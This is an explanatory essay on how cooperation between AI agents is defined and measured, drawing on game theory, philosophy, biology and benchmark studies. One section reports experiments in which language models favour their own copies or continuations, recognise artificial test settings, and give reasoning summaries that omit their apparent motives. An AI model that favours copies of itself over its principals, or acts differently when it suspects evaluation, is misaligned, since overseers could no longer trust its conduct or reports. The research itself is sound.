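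Few real conflicts are exactly zero-sum. If each round of matching pennies also reduced both agents' rewards by 0.1, two equally skilled agents would each gain 0.1 per round on average by agreeing not to play. Stastny and colleagues give the example of people who settle a dispute out of court to avoid the cost of a trial.

With three agents, some can gain together even in a strictly zero-sum game. Suppose agents 1 and 2 can each earn 1 by acting together against agent 3, which loses 2. Both benefit, but the three agents' total gain is zero. Dafoe and colleagues list this kind of exclusion as a possible harm of making agents better at cooperating. Whether agents 1 and 2 count as cooperative depends on whether the standard applies to the pair or to all three.

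## Can the degree of shared interest be measured?

The two-venue game and the prisoner's dilemma both fail the no-conflict condition, but the agents' interests conflict far less in the two-venue game. Several researchers have proposed measures that capture such differences by placing games on a scale from full agreement to full opposition.

### Correlation of payoffs

The simplest measure is the Pearson correlation between the two agents' payoffs across all joint actions. Zizzo (2000) proposed it in *Game Harmony* to measure how far players' interests agree. The correlation is 1 if one agent's payoff is always a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant, and −1 if the two payoffs always add up to the same total. Rescaling either agent's payoffs doesn't change the correlation, so the payoffs don't need to be on a common scale.

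In the stag hunt, each agent's average payoff over the four joint actions is 2.25. Agent 1's payoff is 1.75 above average at AA, 2.25 below at AB, 0.75 above at BA and 0.25 below at BB. Agent 2's deviations are the same with AB and BA swapped. The products of the two agents' deviations at each joint action sum to −0.25. Each agent's squared deviations sum to 8.75, so the correlation between their payoffs is −0.25/8.75, or about −0.03.

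| Game | Correlation | Rank correlation | Is some joint action best for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-reward game | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Stag hunt | −0.03 | 0.2 | yes |
| Two-venue game | 0.99 | 0.8 | no |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.69 | −0.8 | no |

Correlation depends on every joint action, while the no-conflict condition depends only on the best ones. The stag hunt has a shared best outcome despite almost no correlation, and the two-venue game has no shared best outcome despite an almost perfect correlation. A designer deciding whether Friend-Q is safe to use needs to check the condition, since Friend-Q agents reach the best outcome in the stag hunt and earn nothing in the two-venue game.

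The mismatch can be even larger. Suppose two agents have 100 actions each. One joint action gives both agents a reward of 10, and each of the other 9,999 gives 1 to one agent and −1 to the other, with each agent getting the 1 in about half of them. The game meets the no-conflict condition, but the correlation between the agents' rewards is about −0.98.

Rank correlation, in the second-to-last column, uses each agent's ranking of the joint actions instead of the payoffs, so it ignores how much is at stake. If a hunter who hunted a hare alone received 3.9 and the other hunter received −100, the ordinary correlation would fall from −0.03 to −0.35, but the rank correlation would stay at 0.2.

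These measures partly predict how often human players cooperate. *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games* (Zizzo, 2004) reports earlier experiments by Zizzo and Jonathan Tan in which the correlation between measures of this kind and average cooperation rates ranged from 0.56 to 0.96. It was above 0.8 for a set of well-known games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, while the low of 0.56 came from randomly generated games. Zizzo also proves that partial altruism raises the correlation of payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlation rises from −0.69 to 0.64 at a weight of 2/3, the threshold for mutual cooperation.

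With more than two agents, Zizzo averages the correlations over all pairs. This average can't reach −1, because three agents can't all be exact opposites of one another. With n agents, its lowest possible value is −1/(n − 1), or −0.5 for three agents, so scores for groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

### A team game plus a contest

Correlation condenses a game into one number. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, instead split it into two games. If agent 1's payoff is u₁ and agent 2's is u₂, then

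(u₁, u₂) = ((u₁ + u₂)/2, (u₁ + u₂)/2) + ((u₁ − u₂)/2, (u₂ − u₁)/2).

The first part is a team game, in which both agents receive the average of their payoffs. The second is a zero-sum contest over who gets more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the team game gives each agent 3 at AA, 2.5 at AB and BA, and 1 at BB. The contest gives agent 1 a payoff of 0 at AA and BB, −2.5 at AB, and 2.5 at BA.

The split also explains the correlations. Let T be the sum of squared deviations in the team game and D the same sum for one agent in the contest. If both agents' payoffs have equal variance, as they do in all four running games, the correlation is (T − D)/(T + D). In the two-venue game, T is 81.5 and D is 0.5, so almost all the variation in payoffs is common to both agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, T is 2.25 and D is 12.5, so the correlation is negative. In the stag hunt, T is 4.25 and D is 4.5, so the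 correlation is close to zero.

Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out how two players should divide the gains from cooperating. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally.

| | Vendor 2 at airport | Vendor 2 at beach |
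|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Vendor 1 at beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and earn $400 in total. They could earn $680 if vendor 1 had the beach to itself, so the team game is worth $340 to each. In the contest, both vendors would choose the beach, where vendor 1 earns $200 more than vendor 2. Half of that difference, $100, is added to vendor 1's share and subtracted from vendor 2's, which gives $440 for vendor 1 and $240 for vendor 2. They can reach these payoffs if vendor 1 takes the beach and pays vendor 2 $160.

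Kalai and Kalai call this pair of payoffs the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. They show that it is the only solution that satisfies five conditions, including that the total is as high as possible and that a player never loses by gaining an extra option. The coco value is a recommended division of the total and doesn't measure how much the players' interests conflict. In all four running games, neither agent has an advantage in the contest, so the value is an equal split of the highest total, which is 3 each in the prisoner's dilemma and 9.5 each in the two-venue game.

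The value also requires binding agreements, side payments and payoffs in money, and most learning agents have none of these. Kalai and Kalai's longer *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011) adds that the method is limited to two players, because the standard solution of a zero-sum game is defined only for two.

### Ideal and maximal welfare

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study settings in which people each delegate a task to a machine and the machines then interact. Two of their quantities relate directly to the weak no-conflict condition. Ideal welfare is the average payoff if every agent could receive its own maximum at once. Maximal welfare is the highest average payoff they can actually reach.

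The two are equal exactly when some joint action is best for every agent.

- Suppose joint action a is best for every agent. Then each agent receives its maximum at a, so the average payoff at a is the ideal welfare. No average can be higher, so this is also the maximal welfare.
- Suppose the two are equal. Some single joint action a reaches the maximal welfare, because randomising can't beat the best joint action. At a, the agents' shortfalls from their own maxima add up to zero. No shortfall is negative, so each is zero, and a is best for every agent.

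The gap between ideal and maximal welfare therefore measures how far a game falls short of the weak no-conflict condition. The gap is 4 − 4 = 0 in the stag hunt, 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 in the two-venue game, and 5 − 3 = 2 in the prisoner's dilemma. This ordering fits the intuition that the two friends nearly agree and the prisoners don't. But a game can have a gap of zero and still fail the strict condition, as does the earlier game with payoffs (5, 5) at AA and (5, 1) at BB.

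### Collective alignment

Sourbut and colleagues measure agreement over all joint actions with a score they call collective alignment. They first standardize each agent's payoffs. In their experiments, they do this by subtracting the agent's average payoff cᵢ and dividing the resulting values by mᵢ, the square root of the sum of their squares. The result, vᵢ, is the same for any two payoff functions that represent the same preferences, including preferences over lotteries.

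With this standard form, they can compare a person with the machine that acts for them. Individual alignment is

IA = 1 − ½ ‖v(person) − v(machine)‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the size of the difference. It is 1 if the two have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones.

For a whole group, they compare each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total payoff:

CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ) ‖μ − vᵢ‖, where μ = Σᵢ (uᵢ − cᵢ) / Σᵢ mᵢ.

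Agents with more at stake (a larger mᵢ) count for more. The score is 1 only if all agents have the same preferences. For two agents with equal mᵢ, it is 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation of their payoffs, so in the running games it is the correlation on a different scale. That scale is not evenly spaced, and agents with uncorrelated payoffs score 0.29 rather than 0.5.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the gap between ideal and maximal welfare can be large only if collective alignment (CA) is low. With the choices above, the gap is at most the average mᵢ times (1 − CA).

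| Game | Collective alignment | Ideal minus maximal welfare | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-reward game | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 0.28 | 0 | 2.12 |
| Two-venue game | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.08 | 2 | 3.54 |

The bound is fairly close for the two-venue game but uninformative for the stag hunt, where the agents disagree only about outcomes that neither likes best.

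### Collective capabilities

High alignment doesn't ensure a good outcome, as Sourbut and colleagues prove with the traveller's dilemma. In a common version, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. If they name the same number, both receive it. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, and the correlation between them is 0.99, the same as in the two-venue game. But each player does best by naming one less than the other, down to the minimum, so the only Nash equilibrium gives them 2 each when they could have had 100 each.

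Sourbut and colleagues therefore use a separate score for how well the agents work together, which they call collective capabilities (CC). Suppose every agent plays a best response when acting alone. The score then compares the welfare that the agents reliably achieve with the worst Nash equilibrium:

CC = (achieved welfare − worst equilibrium) / (maximal welfare − worst equilibrium).

In the stag hunt, the average payoff is 2 in the worst equilibrium and 4 at most. A pair that hunts hares scores 0, a pair that hunts stags scores 1, and a pair that reliably averages 3 scores 0.5. Prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma score 1 if they cooperate, however they achieve it.

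Agents that make mistakes have a lower baseline. An agent's individual capability is how far its reply gets from its worst possible reply, at 0, to its best, at 1, and the baseline is the worst outcome consistent with the agents' capabilities. This measure gives an odd result for the Friend-Q agents in the two-venue game. They end up at different venues, so each is making its worst possible reply to the other and has an individual capability of 0, although its only error was to assume that the other shared its favourite venue.

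### What the scores imply for the people involved

The main theorem bounds how far the people's average payoff falls short of the best they could have had:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ (1 − IAᵢ) + r* [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term accounts for machines whose goals differ from their owners' goals. In it, m̂ᵢ is the size of person i's payoffs, n is the number of people, and K is a constant that depends on the distance measure. In the square brackets, w₀ is the machines' welfare at their worst equilibrium, w_ε is the lower baseline once they make mistakes, and w* is their maximal welfare. The bracketed terms give the losses from individual mistakes and from failures to cooperate, and r* converts these losses into the people's units.

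The remainder R matters when the machines' payoffs have different relative sizes from their owners'. Suppose two people face the prisoner's dilemma, and the second person's machine has exactly its owner's preferences but with every payoff doubled. Both machines are perfectly aligned with their owners, but their total payoff is highest when only the first cooperates, so machines that perfectly maximise that total would leave the first person with 0. The result is still Pareto-optimal for the two people, which is all that Sourbut and colleagues can guarantee in general. R disappears if all the machines' payoffs are scaled alike or if collective alignment is 1.

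They tested the bounds on randomly generated games. In one set of games with about ten outcomes each, they varied one score at a time, held the others at 0.9 and generated 25 games at each step. The people's average payoff rose with each of the four scores, and collective alignment limited that payoff even when the other three scores were nearly ideal. The same pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the bounds became looser. These tests involved no learning. The researchers computed which outcomes were consistent with the chosen scores and averaged over them, so the results support the mathematics but don't show that the scores predict what learners will do.

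They also tried to estimate the scores from samples of play, in games with 10 to 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capabilities, because judging capabilities requires comparing what the agents achieved with alternatives they may never have tried.

### Which outcomes should count?

Correlation and collective alignment usually weight all joint actions equally, so they depend on how one lists the actions. Zizzo points out that duplicating a strategy changes the correlation. If both hunters have two identical ways to hunt a stag, the correlation in the stag hunt rises from −0.03 to 0.18. If they have two identical ways to hunt a hare instead, it falls to −0.29. One can merge exact duplicates, but this doesn't help with actions that are only nearly the same.

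Options that nobody would take are a bigger problem for correlation. Suppose each prisoner gets a third action that gives both of them −100 whenever either uses it. The correlation rises from −0.69 to 0.999 because both want to avoid the −100 outcomes, yet their original conflict is unchanged. The gap between ideal and maximal welfare is still 2.

Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, avoid such distortions by removing dominated strategies before they compute the rank correlation. In their model of two debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds, the measure was positive wherever they could compute it, and higher in longer debates. But it is undefined when only one strategy survives, so it can't distinguish the prisoner's dilemma, where only mutual defection is left, from the earlier game with two workers and difference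 rewards, where only the good outcome is left.

A measure that counts only equilibria can also hide conflict between players. Zizzo rejected this option in 2000 because the players in the prisoner's dilemma receive equal payoffs at the only equilibrium, even though their interests conflict. Sourbut and colleagues give every outcome some weight because, they argue, how a game turns out doesn't change how much the players' preferences agree.

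Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, instead weight outcomes by how likely they are under the agents' current policies. They simulate play many times from a given state and correlate the agents' estimated returns. This method is practical in tasks with too many joint actions to list, and it allows two agents to be allies in one state and rivals in another.

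They compared the results with human judgement in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for territory. Two players looked at 30 positions and named the friendliest and most hostile powers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlations scored 0.74 for enemies and 0.66 for friends against the stronger player's answers, compared with 0.55 and 0.58 for random rankings. Against the other player's answers, the scores were 0.81 and 0.78, about the same as when the two players' answers were compared with each other.

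This method's result depends on the agents' policies as well as their interests. In the stag hunt, if each agent independently hunts the stag 90% of the time, the correlation is 0.40. If each does so 10% of the time, it is −0.67. The hunters' interests appear aligned in the first case and opposed in the second, although the rewards are the same in both. If the agents never vary their actions, the correlation is undefined.

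### Comparing payoffs between agents

Of these measures, only correlation works without a common scale for different agents' payoffs. If we double agent 2's payoffs in the common-reward game, the agents still rank all lotteries alike, but Kalai and Kalai's split now contains a contest because agent 2 gains more than agent 1 at AA. Treating that difference as a contest makes sense if the payoffs are money, but much less sense if they are numbers a designer picked for training.

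Collective alignment depends on scale even more. It is 0 in the zero-sum version of matching pennies, but multiplying agent 2's payoffs by nine raises it to 0.64, although the agents' preferences are still exactly opposed. It rises because agent 2's payoffs now dominate the group's total. The imaginary agent that represents the group therefore has almost the same preferences as agent 2, and agent 1's disagreement has little weight.

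Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge that "welfare" may mean nothing for artificial agents. But they argue that agents which reach a Pareto-optimal outcome act as if they gave each agent's payoff some weight, and that those weights can be used instead. The weights describe a compromise the agents have already made, so they don't provide a scale for welfare beforehand.

Rescaling an agent's payoffs can change the size of the gap between ideal and maximal welfare, but not whether the gap is zero, because a joint action that is best for everyone remains so after any rescaling. In the prisoner's dilemma, doubling agent 2's payoffs raises the gap from 2 to 2.5 but lowers it from 40% to 33% of the distance between the worst and best conceivable averages.

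## Is cooperation a matter of what agents want or of what they do?

The no-conflict condition, like the identical-reward definition, classifies a situation by the agents' interests, which stay the same whatever the agents do. Under this condition, two agents that hunt hares in the stag hunt are cooperative, but two players who both choose "cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma are not. Philosophers and biologists usually use "cooperation" to describe behavior instead, and their definitions can reverse both classifications.

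### Intending to act together

In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman described what he called shared cooperative activity. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists its three features: mutual responsiveness, meaning that the participants adjust to one another; each participant's commitment to the joint activity; and commitment to mutual support, meaning that each is prepared to help the others do their part.

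Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, restates his account of acting together with the example of two people who travel to Boston together:

- Each intends that they both make the trip.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of the car.
- Each intends that their detailed plans will fit together and that they will respond to each other along the way.
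- Other things being equal, each keeps the intention only as long as the other does.
- All of this is out in the open between them.

Two people who intend to travel together can have different reasons for going, and they also have reason to help each other. If one knows that the other can't manage the luggage alone, refusing to help would be inconsistent with intending that they both travel.

Bratman contrasts acting together with avoiding collisions on a crowded pavement, where people respond to each other constantly but aren't walking together. A Nash equilibrium is similar, since each agent merely does what is best given the others' behaviour. Two Q-learners that settle on hunting stags don't meet Bratman's conditions, because each chooses the action with the higher estimated value and neither has a plan that includes the other's success. Bratman presents his conditions as sufficient,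 not necessary, so this doesn't prove that the Q-learners aren't acting together.

For agents that do make plans, the fourth condition separates the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each hunter intends that they both hunt the stag. If the other keeps this intention, a hunter who drops it gets 3 instead of 4. If the other drops it, a hunter who keeps it gets 0 instead of 2. The payoffs alone make each intention depend on the other. But a prisoner gains by dropping the intention to cooperate whatever the other does. The prisoners' intentions can still depend on each other for another reason, such as an exchange of promises, which Bratman mentions. They could then meet his conditions in a game that fails the no-conflict condition.

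Watching what agents do may not be enough to tell whether they are cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses John Searle's example of people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers could make the same movements as part of a performance, but only the dancers would be acting together. The two groups differ in their intentions, which are distinct from both their preferences and their movements.

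### Cooperative activities and cooperative attitudes

Tuomela (1993), in *What is Cooperation?*, applies the word "cooperative" to both interests and conduct. An activity is of a cooperative type if the participants do at least as well together as separately, and if helping another participant do their part well serves one's own preferences, leaving aside the burden of helping. Tuomela writes that the participants' preferences in these activities are "highly positively correlated". Carrying a table upstairs qualifies, but chess does not, because a player can help an opponent get to the game but can't help the opponent play well without hurting their own chances of winning.

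Participants perform an activity cooperatively if they do their part willingly, accept a reasonable share of any extra work, and are prepared to help even when the activity doesn't require it, provided the benefits of helping outweigh the drawbacks.

| | Willing participants | Reluctant participants |
|---|---|---|
| **Carrying a table** | Each steadies the other on the stairs | Each leaves as much of the weight as possible to the other |
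| **Playing chess** | Each gladly helps set up the board | Each does only what the game requires |

An action can have the right type without the right attitude, or the right attitude without the right type, but Tuomela calls it fully cooperative only if it has both, as in the top-left cell.

Tuomela says that cooperative types correspond roughly to games with "coinciding or nearly coinciding interests". In a note, he cites John Harsanyi's definition of strictly identical interests, under which one player's payoff always rises with the other's, so both rank all joint actions the same way. The hunters don't, and their payoffs have a correlation of −0.03. However, Tuomela is referring to preferences that belong to the activity itself. Once two people have agreed to hunt a stag together, hunting hares is no longer part of what they are doing, and each gains if the other hunts well. The stag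 hunt is therefore a game with partly conflicting interests in which one available activity is of a cooperative type.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder to classify. Tuomela counts many games with mixed interests as noncooperative, but accepts that players may choose mutual cooperation out of a cooperative attitude. If they do so without an agreement, he considers it "coaction", in which people may share a goal but have no joint intention. An agreement would make it a proper joint action, but each player would have an incentive to break the agreement.

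Tuomela also states the condition of correlated preferences in terms of probabilities, but this version doesn't distinguish the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that does its part well must be at least as likely to get its payoff when its partner does its part well as when the partner does the bare minimum. If A means doing one's part well and B means doing the minimum, both games meet this condition. When the partner plays A instead of B, an agent playing A gets 4 instead of 0 in the stag hunt and 3 instead of 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. The condition leaves out what an agent could gain by doing its own part badly, which is the source of conflict in the prisoner's dilemma.

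Tuomela (2011), in *Cooperation as Joint Action*, also distinguishes people who cooperate as individuals, possibly with shared goals, from people who act as a group. Agents with identical rewards are closer to individuals with shared goals, because the reward function doesn't make them think or plan as a group.

### Cooperation without shared intentions

Bratman's and Tuomela's accounts are demanding. Salomone-Sehr argues in *Cooperation* that people can cooperate without sharing an intention. An assembly-line worker may cooperate well with colleagues without caring about the firm's profits or knowing how the work contributes to the finished product. The worker only has to meet the responsibilities of the job.

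Salomone-Sehr also argues that shared intentions aren't sufficient, because people can share an intention even when one of them is coercing or exploiting the other. On this view, people cooperate if they coordinate their activities in ways that don't undermine anyone's agency. Tuomela disagrees about coercion. Someone forced into a joint business venture may participate willingly to avoid a severe punishment, and Tuomela counts this as fully cooperative. Ordinary usage seems to favour Salomone-Sehr, since few people would call it cooperation when one agent pays another not to destroy its property. Salomone-Sehr's condition is harder to apply to a Q-learner, which may not have any agency to undermine.

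Evolutionary biologists need a definition that covers bacteria as well as people. In 2007 Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner defined cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that evolved at least partly because of this benefit. An elephant's dung benefits dung beetles, but the elephant isn't cooperating with them, because it would produce dung even if there were no beetles. Sourbut and colleagues cite their paper to support the point that definitions of cooperation are often inconsistent with one another.

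In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, choosing A always benefits the partner. A hunter who switches from B to A raises the partner's payoff by 4 if the partner hunts the stag and by 1 if the partner hunts a hare. A prisoner who makes the same switch raises the partner's payoff by 3 or 4, depending on what the partner chooses. By the biological definition, whether this counts as cooperation depends on why the behaviour persists.

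The same question applies to behaviour learned in training. Suppose both hunters are learners that have settled on hunting stags. Agent 2 keeps hunting stags because this earns it 4, which makes hunting stags worthwhile for agent 1 too. Agent 1's behaviour therefore persists partly because it benefits agent 2. If agent 2 followed a fixed rule of always hunting stags, agent 1 would learn the same behaviour even if agent 2 got nothing from it. Agent 1 would be cooperating in the first case but not in the second, although its actions and rewards are the same in both.

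In the prisoner's dilemma, choosing A lowers an agent's reward by 1 or 2, so an agent that learns from its own rewards will keep choosing A only if something makes up for the loss. A partner that returns favours could make up for it. Two agents that cooperate for this reason count as cooperative in the biological sense, even though each would do better by defecting on a partner that kept cooperating.

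### Measuring what learning agents do

Some researchers have proposed definitions that can be computed from the behaviour of learning agents. Cuervo and Alzate (2020), in *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, define a cooperation index

ψ = ρ × J,

where J is the performance of the whole system and ρ measures how strongly the agents' actions depend on one another. In their experiments, J is the agents' average total reward. ρ is the mutual information between an agent's actions and those of nearby agents, divided by the entropy of the agents' policies. Mutual information is the amount that one agent's action reveals about the others' actions, and entropy is the unpredictability of an agent's own actions.

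The index gives odd results in small games. If two hunters each independently hunt stags 99% of the time, they earn 3.95 each on average, but their index is 0. If they toss a coin that both can see, and hunt stags on heads and hares on tails, they earn only 3 each but have an index of 3. If they always hunt stags, their actions contain no uncertainty, so ρ is 0 divided by 0 and the index is undefined.

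The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners who use a shared signal to take turns exploiting each other score 2.5, while two who independently cooperate 99% of the time score 0. Agents' actions can also be dependent without the agents responding to each other, as when drivers obey the same traffic light but ignore one another.

The idea worked better as a training method. Cuervo and Alzate tested it in a game in which ten agents collect apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. Agents can also fire a beam that removes others from the game for 25 steps. Each agent's reward came from the apples it collected plus, in one version, a bonus for mutual information. After 10 million training steps, agents with the bonus collected 293 apples each per 1,000-step trajectory, compared with 212 without it, averaged over 30 runs. Equality was 0.95 instead of 0.75,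 on a scale where 1 means that all agents earn the same. Agents with the bonus spent about 18% of the time out of the game, compared with 49% without it.

The agents therefore behaved more cooperatively even though they were competing for apples. It is less clear whether dependence between their actions caused this. As Cuervo and Alzate note, the bonus also encourages agents to vary their actions, so some of the improvement may come from better exploration.

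Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, judge an agent by how well its partner does. They consider repeated two-player games in which neither player knows the other's payoffs. An agent's altruistic regret is the total over all rounds of the difference between the payoff its partner would have received at a benchmark equilibrium and the payoff the partner actually received. The benchmark is a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players. If there are several, the benchmark is the one worst for the partner.

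The table shows agent 1's altruistic regret in one round. The benchmark gives agent 2 a payoff of 4 in the stag hunt and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Game | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2 | −4 | 1 | 0 |

The measure works fairly well in the stag hunt, where agents that hunt hares have positive regret. Oddly, agent 1 also has positive regret at AB, where it hunts the stag and agent 2 doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection has zero regret because it is the only equilibrium, so an agent that always defects against another defector would meet the standard perfectly. Regret is negative at AA, which reflects that the partner is better off there, but an agent that aims only for low regret relative to the benchmark doesn't need negative regret.

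Çelikok and colleagues prove that an agent can achieve low altruistic regret with partners from a population whose members already cooperate well with one another. The agent first imitates members of the population long enough to learn about its partner's preferences. It then commits to a strategy that gives the partner a good payoff if the partner plays its best reply. Çelikok and colleagues describe this as trying to "coerce" the partner, although for the partner's benefit. The result is cooperative as measured by altruistic regret but might not meet Salomone-Sehr's definition.

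### Coding agents with compatible goals

Agents can want compatible outcomes and still work together badly. Action shadowing can cause this among Q-learners, but language-model agents have other difficulties. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time, but neither could see the other's code. A program then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features.

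For every set of features, Khatua and colleagues wrote a solution that passed all the tests, so some outcome always satisfied both agents. If each agent wanted only its own feature to work, the task met only the weak no-conflict condition, because code that left out the other agent's feature could also satisfy it. If both agents wanted the pair to pass the benchmark, their rewards were identical.

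Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks when they worked in pairs, about half the success rate of a single agent adding both features. Across the study's five models, pairs did 30% worse on average. On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, but being able to talk made no significant difference to their success. Messages did help them avoid editing the same lines. When an agent sent a plan at the start, conflicting edits occurred in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But changes can merge cleanly and still not work together. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use.

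Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out what had gone wrong:

- In 42%, an agent ignored what its partner had clearly said it was doing.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or made a promise that its partner couldn't check.
- In 26%, communication broke down, for example because an agent didn't answer a question.

These failures fit Bratman's account well. Agents that ignore their partner's plans or questions lack mutual responsiveness, and agents that break promises lack commitment to the joint activity. Khatua and colleagues define cooperation as a shared goal combined with a willingness to help others beyond one's own responsibilities. They treat coordination as a separate ability, and this is what the agents mostly lacked.

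Part of the gap may arise because a single agent can see all the code it has written, while each member of a pair has to rely on messages about the other's code. The comparison therefore combines the effects of poor teamwork and of having less information. The models date from 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since, so the success rates don't describe current systems.

### Different motives for the same behaviour

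Agents can also behave alike for different reasons. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, distinguish two reasons why a language model might give up something to benefit another. It may value the other's success for its own sake, or it may expect to gain, for instance because the other will return the favour or shares its goals. These motives can lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If the interests of a model's copies come to conflict with its own, it should keep helping them if it cares about them, but stop if it was helping because they shared its goals.

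Perrault and Wilder placed models in a simulated environment where each earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits per round to keep running. A model whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. On each trial, the model under test chose between packages that set the tasks and credits for itself and another model. The researchers varied what each package paid, how they described the other model, and whether future partners would learn of the choice.

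Some of these changes affect only one possible motive. If a model becomes more generous when future partners can see its choices, that is evidence that it cares about its reputation. To test for the other motive, the researchers described the second model either as a "continuation" of the first or as a "fork". Both descriptions said that the second model had a copy of everything in the first model's context, so helping a continuation should be as useful as helping a fork. Usefulness therefore can't explain any difference in how the first model treats them.

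GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown if its continuation would receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork or any other model. With its continuation, it behaved as if it wanted to maximise the total credits of both. It also shared credits and desirable tasks more generously when its choices were public. Perrault and Wilder conclude that it values models it sees as close to itself for their own sake, and cooperates with others mainly because this may benefit it later. GLM 5.3 showed a similar mixture of motives.

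Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone. It valued other models' credits as much as its own and accepted its own shutdown to keep others running. Making its choices public changed little, so reputation doesn't seem to explain its behaviour. The main exception was a model that spent its spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let that model be shut down.

In another condition, the models were told that their evaluation would be repeated many times, with success measured by average credits. Fable then began to favour its own copies over other models, which can be a good strategy when copies make the same choices. GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 mostly became more selfish.

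Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in the task description could change the models' behaviour dramatically, so these results may not hold elsewhere. The models also sometimes recognised that the setting was artificial. GLM 5.3 mentioned this possibility in 19% of a sample of ordinary trials. Asking the models for their reasons wouldn't have been a reliable alternative, because the available summaries of GPT Sol 5.6's reasoning often omitted the motives that its choices suggested.

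### Is reward what a trained agent wants?

Definitions based on interests treat an agent's reward function as a record of what it wants. While an agent is still learning, its reward function is often better evidence of what it wants than its behaviour is. Two Q-learners stuck hunting hares appear to prefer hares, although both would get more reward by hunting stags together.

After training, reward is a less reliable guide to what an agent wants. A trained policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it need not contain any estimate of reward. If all the stags were in the north during training, an agent that learned to look for stags and one that learned to walk north would earn the same rewards. If the stags then moved south, only the first agent would still find them. It would be misleading to say that both agents want stags just because they had the same reward function.

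With language models, even the relevant reward is unclear. The credits in Perrault and Wilder's prompts aren't rewards the models learned from. The models consistently chose more credits over fewer when nothing else differed, but they may only have been playing along with the scenario. Perrault and Wilder write that it isn't clear what models "want". They suggest training models to value an invented currency, but say it's an open question whether this would give more realistic results.

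The alternative is to infer what agents want from their choices, but this can make the original question trivial. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma for credits, and each values the other's credits as much as its own, as Fable seemed to. Both then prefer mutual cooperation to every other outcome, so the game defined by their preferences meets the no-conflict condition. If we always inferred preferences this way, we would conclude that any agents that cooperated had wanted to, and cooperation between agents with conflicting interests would be impossible by definition.

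Sourbut and colleagues avoid this by requiring that their measures of alignment and capability can take any combination of values. To apply such measures, we need evidence of what agents want that doesn't come from the behaviour we are trying to explain. An agent's choices in other situations can provide this evidence if its preferences are stable enough to carry over. A simple learner's reward function can also provide it. But a language model may have no single reward function, because it learns from large amounts of text and often from several kinds of feedback.
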